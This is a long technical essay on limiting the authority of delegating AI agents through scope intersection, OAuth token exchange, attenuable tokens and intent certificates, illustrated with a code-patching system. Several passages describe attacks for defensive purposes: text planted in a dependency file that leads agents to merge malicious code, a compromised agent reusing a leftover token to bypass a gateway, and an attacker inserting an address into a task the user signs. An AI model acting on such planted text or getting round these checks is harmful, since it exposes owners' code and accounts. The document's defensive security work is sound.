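The rule needs both sets because the role list alone would give the patcher its four scopes no matter who called it, and the parent's set alone would let every agent inherit all of its parent's scopes. Red Hat built a demonstration that applies the same operation to a user and an agent. A policy engine intersects the departments whose data the user may see with those the agent is configured to handle, so an agent set up for finance and engineering would see only engineering data while working for an engineer.

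Writers disagree about whether the child may hold the same scopes as the parent. The O'Reilly article calls for strictly fewer at each step. Under that rule, a chain that starts with five scopes would have none left after five hand-offs, and the classifier could never pass its single scope to a helper. The more common version lets the child hold the same scopes, so a system that passes all five down at every hop still complies. The protection then depends on how carefully someone wrote the role lists.

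A list of scopes is also a coarse description of authority. With `repo:write`, the patcher can change the login code as easily as a dependency file. Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, describes a scope in four parts, S = (R, A, D, X):

- R is the set of resources the agent may touch, such as particular files.
- A is the set of action types, such as reading or merging.
- D is the set of data classifications it may handle, such as public or confidential.
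- X is the set of pairs of actions that it may not combine in one session.

Two scopes combine as

S₁ ⊓ S₂ = (R₁ ∩ R₂, A₁ ∩ A₂, D₁ ∩ D₂, X₁ ∪ X₂).

The first three parts shrink as before. The prohibitions add up, because a longer list leaves an agent with less freedom. If the supervisor may not both read confidential files and send messages outside the company, the patcher may not do both either, even if nobody wrote that into its role. The resource part keeps the patcher out of the login code, provided someone limits the patcher's R to dependency files.

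In Muruaga's design, a gateway between the agents and the APIs calculates the new scope. The supervisor's language model isn't involved, so planted text can't make it skip a step.

### Why reachable damage cannot grow down the chain

Muruaga proves that an agent further down a chain can never reach more than the agent that delegated to it. The proof uses a damage budget as well as the scope. Each resource *r* has a score, blast(*r*), between 0 and 1. Each agent *p<sub>i</sub>* has a ceiling, β<sub>max</sub>, and a running total of the budget already consumed, β<sub>consumed</sub>. The agent can reach the resources in its scope whose scores fit within what remains:

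BR<sub>max</sub>(*p<sub>i</sub>*) = R(S(*p<sub>i</sub>*)) ∩ {*r* : blast(*r*) ≤ β<sub>max</sub>(*p<sub>i</sub>*) − β<sub>consumed</sub>(*p<sub>i</sub>*)}.

Suppose the supervisor has a ceiling of 0.9 and has used 0.2. It has 0.7 left, so it can reach deployment settings, which have a score of 0.6. If it delegates to the patcher with a ceiling of 0.7, the patcher inherits the 0.2 already used. The patcher then has 0.5 left and can't reach those settings, even if its scope includes them.

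The theorem is that BR<sub>max</sub>(*p<sub>i</sub>*) ⊆ BR<sub>max</sub>(*p<sub>i−1</sub>*) at every hop. The child's scope is an intersection with the parent's, so it can't include any new resources. The ceiling can't rise, and the child's consumed total starts from the parent's and can't fall, so neither the remaining budget nor the set of resources that fit within it can grow. The child can reach only resources that are both in scope and within budget. Each of these sets is contained in the parent's corresponding set, so the parent could reach everything the child can. The same argument applies to each later hop.

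*Access Control for Agentic AI* (2026) contains a similar proof, without the budget, in which a hand-off may remove capabilities and add obligations or conditions, but not the reverse. The proof assumes that an enforcement point verifies every hand-off and checks every call. If the classifier finds a leftover token and uses it to call GitHub without going through the gateway, the guarantee doesn't apply to that call.

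Both results follow almost directly from the definitions, so most of the practical risk is in the assumptions. Muruaga notes that the reachable damage may stay the same from hop to hop, as it would if every role list contained everything. The theorem also compares agents along a single chain, so if a supervisor starts three workers, each could use the whole remaining budget unless they draw on a shared account. In Muruaga's tests, all 99 delegation scenarios, with chains of two to eight hops, came out as expected.

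### Online narrowing with token exchange

OAuth Token Exchange, also known as RFC 8693, lets a program give an authorization server one token and receive another. Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, define the request and its fields. For the classifier, it could work like this:

1. The supervisor authenticates to the authorization server as itself.
2. It sends its own token as the `subject_token`, which identifies the party on whose behalf the work is being done.
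3. It sends a token identifying the classifier as the `actor_token`. The classifier is the party that will use the new token.
4. It asks for the scope `vuln:read` and names the vulnerability database as the audience.
5. The server validates both tokens, applies its policy and issues a new token.
6. The supervisor passes the new token to the classifier.

Decoded, the new token might contain these fields (the values are invented):

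```
{
  "iss": "https://login.patching.example",
  "sub": "patching-owner",
  "aud": "https://vulns.example",
  "exp": 1767226200,
  "scope": "vuln:read",
  "act": {
    "sub": "classifier",
    "act": { "sub": "supervisor" }
  }
}
```

The `sub` field names the person who authorized the system. The outermost `act` field names the current actor, and each `act` field nested inside another names the previous actor, so the earliest actor is at the deepest level.

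The supervisor should make the request. If the classifier made it, it would first need the supervisor's broad token, and since an exchange normally leaves the old token valid, the classifier would end up holding both tokens.

If the supervisor lists several scopes and several services as audiences in one token exchange, it requests every scope at every service. The planner needs `vuln:read` at the database and `repo:read` at GitHub, so the supervisor should make a separate exchange for each.

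#### Does the new token have to be narrower?

"OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange" does not require the new token's scopes to be a subset of the old token's. The `scope` parameter is optional, and the server's policy determines the result. The document mentions that the new token might have a narrower scope and suggests using scopes to limit abuse. In its worked example of impersonation, both tokens carry the scopes `orders`, `profile` and `history`, and the new one expires about 50 minutes after the old one.

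An administrator who wants narrowing therefore has to configure it:

S(issued) = S(requested) ∩ S(parent) ∩ S(role).

A server that checks the request only against the classifier's own registration, and not against the supervisor's scopes, could issue a scope that the supervisor never held. The optional `may_act` field names a party allowed to act for the token's subject, and the administrator can also use it to refuse an exchange for anyone else.

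#### Why earlier actors don't count

When an API decides whether to allow a call, it must consider only the token's top-level fields and the current actor. Jones and colleagues describe the earlier actors nested in the token as "informational only". If the classifier appeared as an earlier actor in the patcher's token, GitHub could log this but couldn't refuse the merge because of it.

Their explanation is that the current actor stands for the whole history that led to it. This makes sense if the authorization server took the history into account when it issued the token. GitHub has no policy about one company's internal classifier and would have little basis for judging it. But if the authorization server failed to narrow the scopes, the API isn't supposed to make up for it by reading the chain.

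The chain may not be reliable in any case. Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, point out that the standard has no common rules for preserving, extending or validating the list of actors across successive exchanges. They propose six ways to do so. McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, addresses the lack of a consistent way to represent an actor across different kinds of OAuth token. Both documents are Internet-Drafts. *HDP* (2026) instead proposes a separate, signed history of hand-offs that travels with the task and that anyone can verify offline, while OAuth continues to issue the access tokens.

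### Offline narrowing by the token's holder

Token exchange requires a call to the authorization server at every hand-off. Niyikiza (2026), in *Attenuating Authorization Tokens for Agentic Delegation Chains*, argues that this is impractical for agents that make calls in quick succession or have unreliable connections. The alternative is a token whose scope holders can narrow but not widen. The idea comes from capabilities, unforgeable tokens of authority that operating-system researchers proposed in the 1960s.

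Macaroons are a simple version. The issuer has a secret key *K* and computes a code from the key and the token's identifier. Each restriction then produces a new code from the previous one:

*T*₀ = HMAC(*K*, identifier)
*T*₁ = HMAC(*T*₀, "scope is `vuln:read`")
*T*₂ = HMAC(*T*₁, "expires at 10:06")

The supervisor gives the classifier the identifier, the two restrictions and *T*₂. The classifier can add a third restriction by computing *T*₃. It can't remove the second, because that would require *T*₁, which nobody can feasibly compute from *T*₂. A server that knows *K* repeats the calculation and compares the result with the value it received.

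Macaroons have the same weakness as the HMAC in Donno and colleagues' test, because every server that can check a macaroon holds *K* and can forge one. A basic macaroon is also a bearer token.

Biscuits replace the shared secret with public-key signatures, so a server can check a token without being able to create one. A Biscuit's conditions are written in a form of Datalog, a logic language, and the server must run a small logic engine to evaluate them.

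#### One chain, block by block

*AIP* uses Biscuits for chains of agents and adds agent identities and rules for sending the tokens over MCP and A2A. Suppose the supervisor delegates to the planner, which then calls the classifier itself. A simplified token would grow like this:

```
Block 0: authority, signed by the company's system
  scopes:   vuln:read repo:read repo:write pr:create pr:merge
  depth:    at most 3 delegations
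  expires:  10:30

Block 1: delegation, signed by the supervisor
  to:       planner
  scopes:   vuln:read repo:read
  context:  "plan patches for the 10:02 push"
  expires:  10:15

Block 2: delegation, signed by the planner
  to:       classifier
  scopes:   vuln:read
  context:  "identify the package ecosystem"
  expires:  10:06
```

The classifier sends all three blocks with its call. The receiving server looks up the company's public key and verifies the signatures. It then checks that no block widens the scopes or extends the expiry of the previous block, that the chain isn't too long, and that every delegation has a stated context. If the classifier added a fourth block granting a helper `pr:merge`, the server would reject the token, because Block 2 doesn't contain that scope.

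In *AIP*'s tests, the software rejected all 100 attempts to widen a scope. An ordinary signed JWT did equally well on its version of that test. Only *AIP* caught chains that were too long and delegations with no context, but an ordinary JWT has no rules about either. *AIP*'s real advantage is that the planner can create Block 2 without contacting a server.

#### Attenuating tokens as JWTs

Niyikiza's draft stays closer to OAuth. Each token is a JWT that contains a hash of its parent, a depth counter and the holder's public key. The classifier can't drop its own token from the chain and present the planner's, because it would have to sign the call with the planner's private key.

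These tokens list tools and the argument values each tool will accept. The patcher's token could permit writing only to `pom.xml` and `package.json`. Once a token restricts one of a tool's arguments, the server must reject any argument the token doesn't mention, so forgetting to list an argument doesn't leave it unrestricted.

The draft also separates delegation tokens from execution tokens. The supervisor makes no API calls, so it could hold a delegation token that lets it hand out `pr:merge` but not merge anything. The two kinds of token must use different keys, but that alone wouldn't stop a compromised supervisor from generating a second key and issuing itself an execution token. *AGENTCAP* (2026) would help by requiring an administrator to write an explicit rule for each type of agent that may delegate to another type. This control would only work if agents couldn't choose their own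 type.

Niyikiza deliberately leaves out the `sub` field because nothing in the design would stop a delegating agent from putting a false name there. The chain therefore proves which keys took part, but auditors can't use it to identify the user.

### Choosing between online and offline narrowing

| | Token exchange | Tokens the holder can restrict |
|---|---|---|
| Time for each hand-off | A request to the authorization server | Usually under a millisecond of local computation |
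| If the authorization server is down | No new hand-offs | Hand-offs continue |
| Revocation | Canceling the parent token may not cancel the child | Mostly by short expiry |
| Several organizations | They must link their authorization servers in advance | Each verifier needs the root's public key and a reason to trust it |
| Current support | An IETF standard, in commercial products | Libraries, prototypes and drafts |

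Avoiding dependence on a server that might be unreachable is a better reason to use offline tokens than speed. Muruaga's gateway narrows and re-signs a scope in a median of 0.015 milliseconds, and *Access Control for Agentic AI* cites cA2A, which verifies a chain in about 0.22 milliseconds per hop. But language models are slow. *AIP* reports a real delegation between two agents that took 2,749 milliseconds in total, of which its own protocol took about 2.4. If an authorization server took 50 milliseconds to reply, the exchange would add less than 2% to that job.

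Revocation is awkward with both. Suppose the administrator discovers at 10:03 that someone has compromised the classifier. With token exchange, revoking the supervisor's token doesn't cancel the classifier's unless the server is set up to pass the revocation on. With the *AIP* chain above, the classifier's token works until 10:06, long enough for 150 more calls at the earlier rate of 3,000 an hour. *AIP* favors tokens that last less than an hour over a revocation system. *AGENTCAP* instead checks every hop for revocation each time it verifies a chain, without reusing earlier results. This closes the gap but needs up-to-date revocation data, so it loses some of the independence that makes offline tokens attractive.

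Ibrahim and Li avoid the problem by keeping permissions out of tokens. Their system stores users, agents, sessions and resources in a central graph. An agent may open a folder only if it has an active session in the right project and a path of delegations connects it to a user who may open the folder. Deleting either the path or the session makes the next check fail. The drawback is that every agent must be able to reach a central service, a dependence that offline tokens avoid.

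The strongest case for offline tokens is work that crosses company boundaries. South finds that OAuth works well within one trust domain, such as a company's internal tools, but less well across several. An *AIP* verifier can fetch another company's public key from a web address and check the chain without a prior link between authorization servers. The signature proves who granted the authority, but the verifier still has to decide whether that company was entitled to grant it. The two companies also need to use the same names for permissions. Niyikiza recommends naming each tool with a web address that includes a version, so that everyone in the chain is referring to the same tool.

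Token exchange has better product support. Cyber Jack (2026), in *FusionAuth Adds OAuth Controls for Customer AI Agents*, reports that FusionAuth, a login and identity platform, added token exchange to its Enterprise plan in November 2026. Administrators can restrict the permissions that an exchange grants. The article advises customers to test whether the services that receive these tokens enforce their scopes. Microsoft's *Multi-Agent Delegation Chains* documents a toolkit for agent developers. Its `delegate()` function gives a child agent only a subset of its parent's capabilities. Biscuit has libraries in several languages, but its tokens are useful only with APIs that accept them. A company could put a gateway in front of GitHub that verifies the chain and then calls GitHub with an ordinary token, which the gateway would have to guard closely.

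Token exchange with the three-way intersection is probably simpler for the patching system, which has one owner and four agents. Offline tokens make more sense if the company later lets an outside firm's agents join the chain.

### When the intersection is empty

The rule works smoothly as long as each agent delegates to one that needs less. Suppose the company reorganizes the patching system so that the classifier, once it recognizes an ecosystem, calls the right patcher directly. The calculation becomes

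{`vuln:read`} ∩ {`repo:read`, `repo:write`, `pr:create`, `pr:merge`} = ∅.

The patcher receives no scopes and never writes the patch, even though no one has attacked the system and every component has followed its instructions. If the planner made the call, the patcher would receive only `repo:read`. That failure may be harder to diagnose, because the patcher would read the files, prepare a patch and fail only when it tried to save it.

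The cleanest solution is usually to redesign the chain so that the classifier returns its answer to the supervisor, which then delegates to the patcher from its own authority. The intersection then contains all four scopes, and the classifier still holds only one. Goswami's system already works this way. But the supervisor has to take part in every step and needs broad authority to delegate.

Otherwise, the patcher needs new authority from someone entitled to grant it. It could ask the system's owner to approve the merge, or ask the authorization server for a short-lived token under a policy that permits patches after a code push. Microsoft recommends such temporary elevation, with extra approval for high-impact actions and an automatic return to baseline permissions afterward. But South warns that users who face thousands of approval requests will approve them by reflex. New authority must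 also depend on evidence about the task, because a server that grants it whenever the classifier asks has effectively given the classifier `pr:merge`.

Teams are tempted to add the patcher's four scopes to the classifier's role instead, because it takes one line of configuration and makes the error go away. Microsoft describes a similar pattern, in which a team gives an agent read access, finds that the workflow now also needs to fix things, grants broader access than it intended and moves on. Here the classifier would again hold five scopes, as it did with the shared token. Automated checks wouldn't catch this, because the scopes passed on at each hop would still be a subset of those at the hop before. A reviewer should therefore look at changes to the role lists as well as the tokens, and ask which agent's failure prompted each addition.

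### Why narrowing does not stop a confused deputy

Suppose the supervisor calls each worker in turn and every token is as narrow as its task allows. An outside contributor plants a claim in a dependency file that a flaw is critical and that the contributor's pull request fixes it. The classifier includes this claim in its answer, and the supervisor acts on it by telling the patcher to merge the pull request. The patcher has a legitimate `pr:merge` scope, delegated by an agent entitled to do so. GitHub merges the malicious code even though the scopes were intersected correctly at every delegation.

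The classifier never gained a scope. According to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), language models are especially prone to this failure because developers generally don't train them to question the authority behind an instruction. In a variant, an agent without the permission starts a new agent to do the forbidden work. Narrowing the scope prevents this if the new agent's authority comes only from the agent that started it, but not if the platform gives every new patcher the standard patcher credentials.

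Tallam (2026) is more optimistic, arguing in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* that a system can rule out the confused deputy by limiting each agent to the intersection of everyone's authority along the delegation chain. That would have protected the billing file in Hardy's case, since the user had no permission to write to it. It would also stop a classifier that delegated directly to the patcher, but it would block legitimate patches too, because in both cases someone in the chain lacks the authority to patch.

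But in the attack above, the delegation chain runs from the owner to the supervisor to the patcher. The classifier isn't in it because it contributed only text. The system could add every agent whose text influenced a request to the chain, but since the patcher's work depends on the classifier's answer, the intersection would then be empty for both good and bad patches.

Narrowing still limits what a deceived patcher can do. If its token permits changes only to dependency files, planted text can't make it rewrite the login code. The text could still make it switch the project to a malicious version of a library, because changing library versions is the patcher's job.

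## State the user's intent in a form a server can check

GitHub could refuse a malicious version of a library if the patcher's token specified which version the task called for, but the token lists only permissions. Surapani and colleagues point out that a scope such as `files.read` also doesn't specify which documents are relevant, which recipients are permitted, how many calls are allowed or when the task is over. In their view, the user states only a goal and the agent picks the steps, so the unsolved problem is how to turn a request in ordinary language into limits a server can enforce, not how to format the token.

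### What the user wrote and what the server enforces

No server can observe what a user had in mind, so Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents*, start from what the user wrote. Suppose the request is "patch library X in repository Y". They would distinguish:

- Expressed intent, which is the request as the user typed it.
- Inferred intent, which is a parser's reading of the request, perhaps "update X in `pom.xml`, open a pull request and merge it".
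- Authorized intent, which is the part of that reading that existing policy allows. If the company lets only people merge, the merge drops out.
- The operational certificate, which is the short-lived record that a gateway checks each call against. It might allow one change to X's version in `pom.xml`, as a draft pull request.

In this example, the parser added the merge, but the user may have wanted only a pull request to review. Checking the parser's reading against company policy won't catch the mistake if the agent has permission to merge for other jobs.

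Zhu and Wang therefore give two separate guarantees. The first is that a certificate can never allow more than the existing policy does, even if an attacker has manipulated the parser. The second is that the agent stays within the user's request. This is harder to guarantee because it holds only if the certificate reflects the request, the gateway has accurate information about what each tool does, and no call bypasses the gateway.

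They also allow only the authenticated user's message and trusted facts about the request to contribute to a certificate. Attachments, web pages, tool output, the assistant's earlier replies and its long-term memory may help the agent plan, but they can't authorize anything. If a user asks for a summary of a document that contains the words "export all records", the certificate still covers only the summary.

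In the patching system, this rule would exclude the dependency files and the classifier's answer. A code push starts the job, so the owner's standing instructions have to serve as the expressed intent.

A strict rule about sources leaves a practical problem, because the user rarely supplies every value the task needs. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) suggests separating evidence from authority. A trusted directory can supply a recipient's address but can't approve sending anything there. Similarly, the vulnerability database could supply the number of the fixed version but couldn't authorize a merge.

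Zhu and Wang ran 306 trials with language models in the loop, and no unsafe action went through. The system still accepted unsafe authority at a rate of 9% to 27%, but only in drafts it had not executed. A stricter check removed these drafts but also substantially reduced useful work. When they supplied reference certificates, their combined measure of unsafe exposure fell from 1 to 0. They conclude that the main remaining difficulty is writing a precise certificate.

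### Who writes the record, and when

The available forms differ in who writes them and how much that party knows at the time.

| Form | Who writes it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Structured authorization details | The client program, usually with the user's approval | When it requests a token |
| Step in a registered workflow | An administrator | Before any task begins |
| Muruaga's intent specification | Whoever starts the session | At the start of the session |
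| Scopes matched by a model | A model at the authorization server | When the agent requests access |
| Natural-language slice | Each server, from text the user signed | When the user submits the task |

### Structured authorization details

*OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests* (RFC 9396; Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell, 2023) adds a parameter named `authorization_details` to OAuth, and is the only IETF standard among these forms. Flanagan (2026), in *OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become*, notes that the IETF's OAuth group is discussing several newer proposals, some prompted by agents, but that discussing a proposal doesn't make it a standard.

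The parameter holds a list of JSON objects. One of the standard's examples describes a payment of 123.50 euros to a named merchant. For the patch task, a client might send this (the type, the address and the last two fields are invented):

```
[{
  "type": "https://patching.example/dependency_update",
  "locations": ["https://git.example/api"],
  "actions": ["set_version", "open_pull_request"],
  "identifier": "repository-Y",
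  "package": "X",
  "file": "pom.xml"
}]
```

Only the `type` field is mandatory, and it determines which other fields may appear. The authorization server must refuse a type or field it doesn't recognize. It shows the request to the user, and the token carries whatever the user approved, so the resource server can enforce those limits. If no user is present, for example after a code push, the authorization server checks the request against the client's policy.

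The authorization server can also fill in values that the client doesn't know. In an example from Lodderstedt and colleagues, a client asks to read a medical record without knowing its number. The user picks the record on the approval screen, and the server adds the number. A company could let a developer choose the repository in the same way.

These objects can easily be broader than they look, because each one grants every combination of the values in the standard's common fields. An object that lists `read` and `write` along with `contacts` and `photos` allows reading and writing both, so a client that needs only to read contacts and write photos has to send two objects. The patcher would likewise need one object for reading the whole repository and another for writing `pom.xml`, because a single object combining them would let it write to every file. The example above is also too broad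 because it has no version field, so a malicious version of X would match it.

Narrowing these objects at a hand-off is difficult in the same way as comparing scope names from different services. Lodderstedt and colleagues define no general way to tell which of two requests is broader, so an administrator who wants to intersect the supervisor's authority with the patcher's role must write comparison rules for each type.

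The request normally travels through the user's browser, where an attacker could alter it unless the client signs it or sends it directly to the authorization server. An attacker could also plant text that influences the agent before it writes the request. Signing and direct delivery don't help against that, so the remaining safeguard is the user's approval or the client's policy.

Clients also need to know which fields an API expects. They currently depend on agreements made in advance, according to the Internet-Draft *OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Signaling* (Zehavi, 2026). The draft would let clients look up the format and let servers report when a request lacks necessary details. If an agent copied the missing details straight into its next request, that request would record what the tool required, which may not be what the user asked for.

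### A step in a registered workflow

If the same job recurs, an administrator can write the steps down once. The patch task might match this entry:

```
workflow:  dependency-patch, version 3
step 4:    set the version of one package
agent:     patcher
requires:  step 2 (look up the fixed version)
           step 3 (owner approves the package)
next:      step 5 (open a pull request)
```

If the token identifies the workflow and the step, a server can refuse a call that comes from the wrong agent or arrives out of order, whereas a list of scopes can't express the order of calls.

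The main strength of this form is that the administrator writes the steps before any attacker's text arrives, so a comment in a dependency file can't add a step. The comment can still influence a step's values. If step 4 accepts any package and version, planted text may determine which are used.

Registered steps are often too narrow. Suppose the fixed version of X renames a function, and the patcher has to change the code that calls it. The workflow has no step for that, so the job stops. A team may then be tempted to add a step called "make other necessary changes", which would cover almost anything.

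### Muruaga's intent specification

Muruaga's specification, written Ψ, describes one session. The person or system that starts the session declares it in advance, and the model can't revise it later. For the patch task it might contain:

```
objective:   "patch library X in repository Y"
resources:   osv.dev/*   repository-Y/*
actions:     read   write   open_pull_request
prohibited:  repository-Y/login/*
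map:         read               osv.dev/*   repository-Y/*
             write              repository-Y/pom.xml
             open_pull_request  repository-Y/*
```

The gateway checks the prohibitions first, and they override everything else. If an action appears in the optional map, the gateway then uses the resources listed there for that action. Without the map, the patcher could write to every file in the repository outside the login directory, because the general lists allow every listed action on every listed resource.

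The specification can't widen the agent's scope. Muruaga requires its resources and actions to be subsets of those the agent already has, so for every action *a*,

Admit<sub>Ψ</sub>(*a*) ⇒ Admit<sub>S</sub>(*a*).

The specification admits only actions that the scope S also admits, so a careless author can fail to narrow the scope but can't widen it. The definition includes no check that the lists match the objective, so a narrow objective can come with very broad lists.

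This form is more flexible than a registered workflow because the agent can take its steps in any order. But the specification covers only kinds of action and names of resources, so a server checking against it can't distinguish writing a safe version number to `pom.xml` from writing a malicious one. Muruaga leaves the checking of arguments to other mechanisms, and reports that binding sessions to intent sharply reduced destructive actions in tests but did not eliminate them.

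### Scopes chosen by a model

All of these records require someone to anticipate the task in a structured form. El Helou, Troiani and colleagues (2025), in *Delegated Authorization for Agents Constrained to Semantic Task-to-Scope Matching*, let a language model decide which of the requested permissions fit the user's words. A trusted proxy captures the original request before the agent sees it and passes a copy to the authorization server. The agent must send its own requests for access through the same proxy. If it asks for too much, the result might be:

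```
task:       "patch library X in repository Y"
requested:  repo:read  repo:write  pr:create  repo:delete
granted:    repo:read  repo:write  pr:create
```

The Cisco researchers tried two ways of deciding which tools suit a task. In the similarity method, a model writes a description of the ideal tool for the task, and software measures how close each available tool's description comes to it. In the reasoning method, the authorization server asks a model whether one requested tool is suitable for the task.

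They had no dataset that paired tasks with both suitable and unsuitable requests, so they built one, called ASTRA, from 12 public MCP servers with 10 to 90 tools each. GPT-4o wrote tasks that needed one, two or three tools without naming them. Of the unsuitable requests, 80% were for another tool on the same server and 20% for a tool on a different server. GPT-4o also did the matching.

On tasks that needed one tool, the reasoning method was right 96% of the time and the similarity method 77%. The similarity method rejected almost half the tools that the tasks needed. Only the reasoning method could handle several tools, and it got worse as their number grew:

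| Tools needed | Correct decisions | Needed tools approved | Approved tools that were suitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96% | 99% | 93% |
| 2 | 86% | 82% | 89% |
| 3 | 72% | 57% | 81% |

Errors add up over a whole task. When El Helou and colleagues combined the decisions for tasks with three tools, the false negative rate reached 0.78, so most of these tasks would probably have stalled for lack of a tool. On Toucan, an existing dataset whose requests usually describe each action, the method approved 86% of the needed tools even when a task required three. So part of the problem is that people leave steps unstated. Newer models may also do better than GPT-4o.

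The method's resistance to an attacker is harder to judge. The researchers drew the unsuitable requests at random, whereas a compromised agent would ask for something that sounds relevant, such as `pr:merge` when the task is a patch. The model also assesses tools without their arguments, so approving a merge doesn't determine which pull request the agent may merge.

Some tasks also have no single smallest sufficient permission. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) describes a Microsoft task with two sufficient permissions, neither of which includes the other. Suppose one permission covered every file in repository Y and another covered dependency files in every repository. Either would let the planner read `pom.xml` in repository Y, and someone would have to decide which unneeded access mattered less.

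Several systems use a model's judgment at the moment of delegation:

- CAPMAS, by Veski, Guerraoui and Froelicher, combines semantic scope selection with macaroons, according to Zhou and Zhang. The macaroon prevents later agents from widening the choice. It would preserve a mistaken choice just as faithfully.
- *From Procedures to Permissions* (2026) trains the delegating agent itself to choose narrower tools and folders for its sub-agents. In one case, it divided a boundary dispute among an image analyst, a survey analyst and a legal analyst, and the team still finished the task. But a compromised orchestrator would be choosing the limits on its own helpers.
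- *SentinelAgent* (2026) puts the text of the intent in the delegation token along with a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Similar vectors are weak evidence for exact details, since "merge pull request 14" and "merge pull request 41" mean almost the same thing to such a measure.

### PAuth's natural-language slices

*Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang et al., 2026) proposes that the server check every argument. It distinguishes an operator, such as "transfer", from an operation, such as "transfer $100 to Bob". OAuth scopes normally authorize operators. The paper's system, PAuth, authorizes only the operations that the user's task implies.

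Their main example is a request to pay a quarter of a Citi credit card balance from a Chase account if the balance is over $1,000. It works like this:

1. The user reviews and signs the text of the task. The agent's software sends it to Citi and Chase, with descriptions of the available tools.
2. A language model at each bank translates the text into a short program in a restricted form of Python. If the program still breaks the rules after two retries, the bank authorizes nothing in advance.
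3. Ordinary software takes from the program only what determines each call the bank should expect. This is the slice. The bank never runs the program itself.
4. The agent asks Citi for the balance. Citi returns $1,200 in an "envelope", which ties the number to the call that produced it and carries Citi's signature.
5. The agent asks Chase to pay $300 and attaches Citi's envelope.
6. Chase verifies the signature, confirms that 1,200 is more than 1,000, and divides by four. The amount and the recipient match, so it makes the payment.

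In simplified form, Chase's slice is:

```
let bal = Citi.getBalance("Me@Citi")
assert bal > 1000
Chase.transfer("Me@Chase", "Citi@Chase", bal / 4)
```

If planted text leads the agent to request $301 or a different recipient, Chase asks the user about that exact payment. The agent can't invent a larger balance because it can't forge Citi's signature.

A slice for the patch task might be:

```
let fix = osv.fixed_version("X")
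assert fix is not None
github.set_version("Y", "pom.xml", "X", fix)
```

This would stop the patcher from installing a malicious version that an attacker suggested, because the version would have to come from the vulnerability database. But the tools in this slice are hypothetical. GitHub would need a tool that accepts a version number instead of a whole file, and osv.dev would need to sign its answers. A company could instead run a trusted proxy that does the checking and holds the OAuth token for GitHub.

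PAuth is much less useful if the patcher has to write new code. No server can predict what a language model will write, so the slice contains a placeholder that no actual value matches, and the server has to prompt the user each time.

#### How Sharma and colleagues tested it

AuthBench combines tasks from AgentDojo, an existing test of agent security with banking, messaging, travel and office tasks, with five new shopping tasks that involve both a store and a bank, for a total of 100. For each task, it replays a correct run, then makes calls that change an amount or recipient, use a tool the task doesn't need, or skip a condition. It makes 634 of these altered calls in total.

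| Version of the tasks | Tasks completed without asking the user | Off-task calls blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording | 71 of 100 | 634 of 634 |
| Refined wording | 100 of 100 | 634 of 634 |

"Blocked" means the server would ask the user for permission. The results were the same inside AgentDojo and on OpenClaw, a separate agent platform where the servers exchanged envelopes over a network. GPT-4.1 did the translation, and three other models made no errors on the subsets they tried. Two of the researchers inspected the slices for all 100 tasks and found them correct. Translation cost $0.002 to $0.038 per task, depending on the model, and each server has to pay for its own.

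The blocking result is strong evidence that the checks work once a server has a correct slice, but the 100% completion rate depends on the refined wording. One original task asked the agent to invite a new colleague to Slack using details from a message, and its refined version gave the colleague's name, email address and channels. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that most of their task descriptions were unambiguous and self-contained, which favored the system.

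An attacker can also exploit the refinement. An agent can avoid later questions by looking up such details first, adding them to the task and highlighting them for the user to confirm. If someone has tampered with the message, the attacker's email address goes into the text that the user signs. PAuth's guarantee assumes that users review every task carefully, which may be realistic for one highlighted address but is less so for a long list.

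Sharma and colleagues argue that translation errors would nearly always be harmless, because a faulty rule is unlikely to match an attacker's chosen amount and recipient. Their argument doesn't cover a rule that is missing a condition. If the model left out the $1,000 test, Chase would accept a correctly calculated payment that the user had not authorized. The translating model has no web access, which removes one source of planted instructions, but it does read the tool descriptions, and Zhu and Wang count malicious ones among the threats to agent systems.

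### Can finer scopes express a task?

Sharma and colleagues argue that no refinement of scopes would be enough. Defining one for every combination of amount, recipient and account would create too many scopes to manage. Amounts are continuous, so scopes would have to divide them into ranges, such as transfers up to $500. Some values also don't exist when the user gives permission, because another server supplies them later. Asking the user to confirm every call would encourage the reflexive approvals South warns about.

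These objections are convincing against a fixed list of scopes. Structured details avoid the first two because the client fills in the amount and recipient for each request. RFC 9396 can already express "transfer $100 to Bob". Sharma and colleagues reply that each call would then need its own authorization, which would bring back the stream of confirmations. They are right if a person must approve each call, but an authorization server can approve routine requests by policy.

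As a middle course, *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) proposes translating instructions into structured permissions that people can review, audit and keep under version control. For the patch task, the permissions could specify the repository, file and package, and a policy could require a version that the vulnerability database lists as fixed. A gateway could check the database itself, without signed envelopes.

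A policy is a poor substitute for a value the user has stated. In Sharma and colleagues' example, a $500 spending limit doesn't entitle an agent to pay $499 when the user said $100. But structured details can hold the $100, leaving the policy to cover values nobody knew in advance. Slices have a clear advantage when such a value is calculated across several services, particularly if the gateway can't repeat the calculation. AuthBench doesn't measure the size of that advantage, because it compares PAuth with ordinary scopes and not with structured details plus a policy.

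### Choosing a form

The choice depends on how much of the final call someone can specify before work starts and whether a mistake is reversible.

1. List the calls the task may require. Mark each argument as known at the start, obtainable from a trusted service, or left to the agent. For the patch task, the repository and package are known, the version is obtainable, and the agent writes the description of the pull request.
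2. If the same calls recur in the same order, register a workflow. Add structured details for the values that change from one run to the next.
3. If the order varies but the arguments are known, use structured details where the API supports them. Muruaga's specification at a gateway is a reasonable alternative when limits on files and actions are enough.
4. If a costly call depends on a value from another service, use a slice or have the gateway fetch the value and compare. If neither is possible, ask a person to approve the value itself.
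5. If nobody can predict the calls and mistakes are cheap, as with reading public data, let a model choose scopes from a maximum that an administrator has set.
6. If the calls are unpredictable and mistakes are costly, split the task. For a request to find duplicate records and delete one, Zhu and Wang issue a certificate that allows only searching. After the user has picked a record and confirmed the deletion, they issue another for that record alone.

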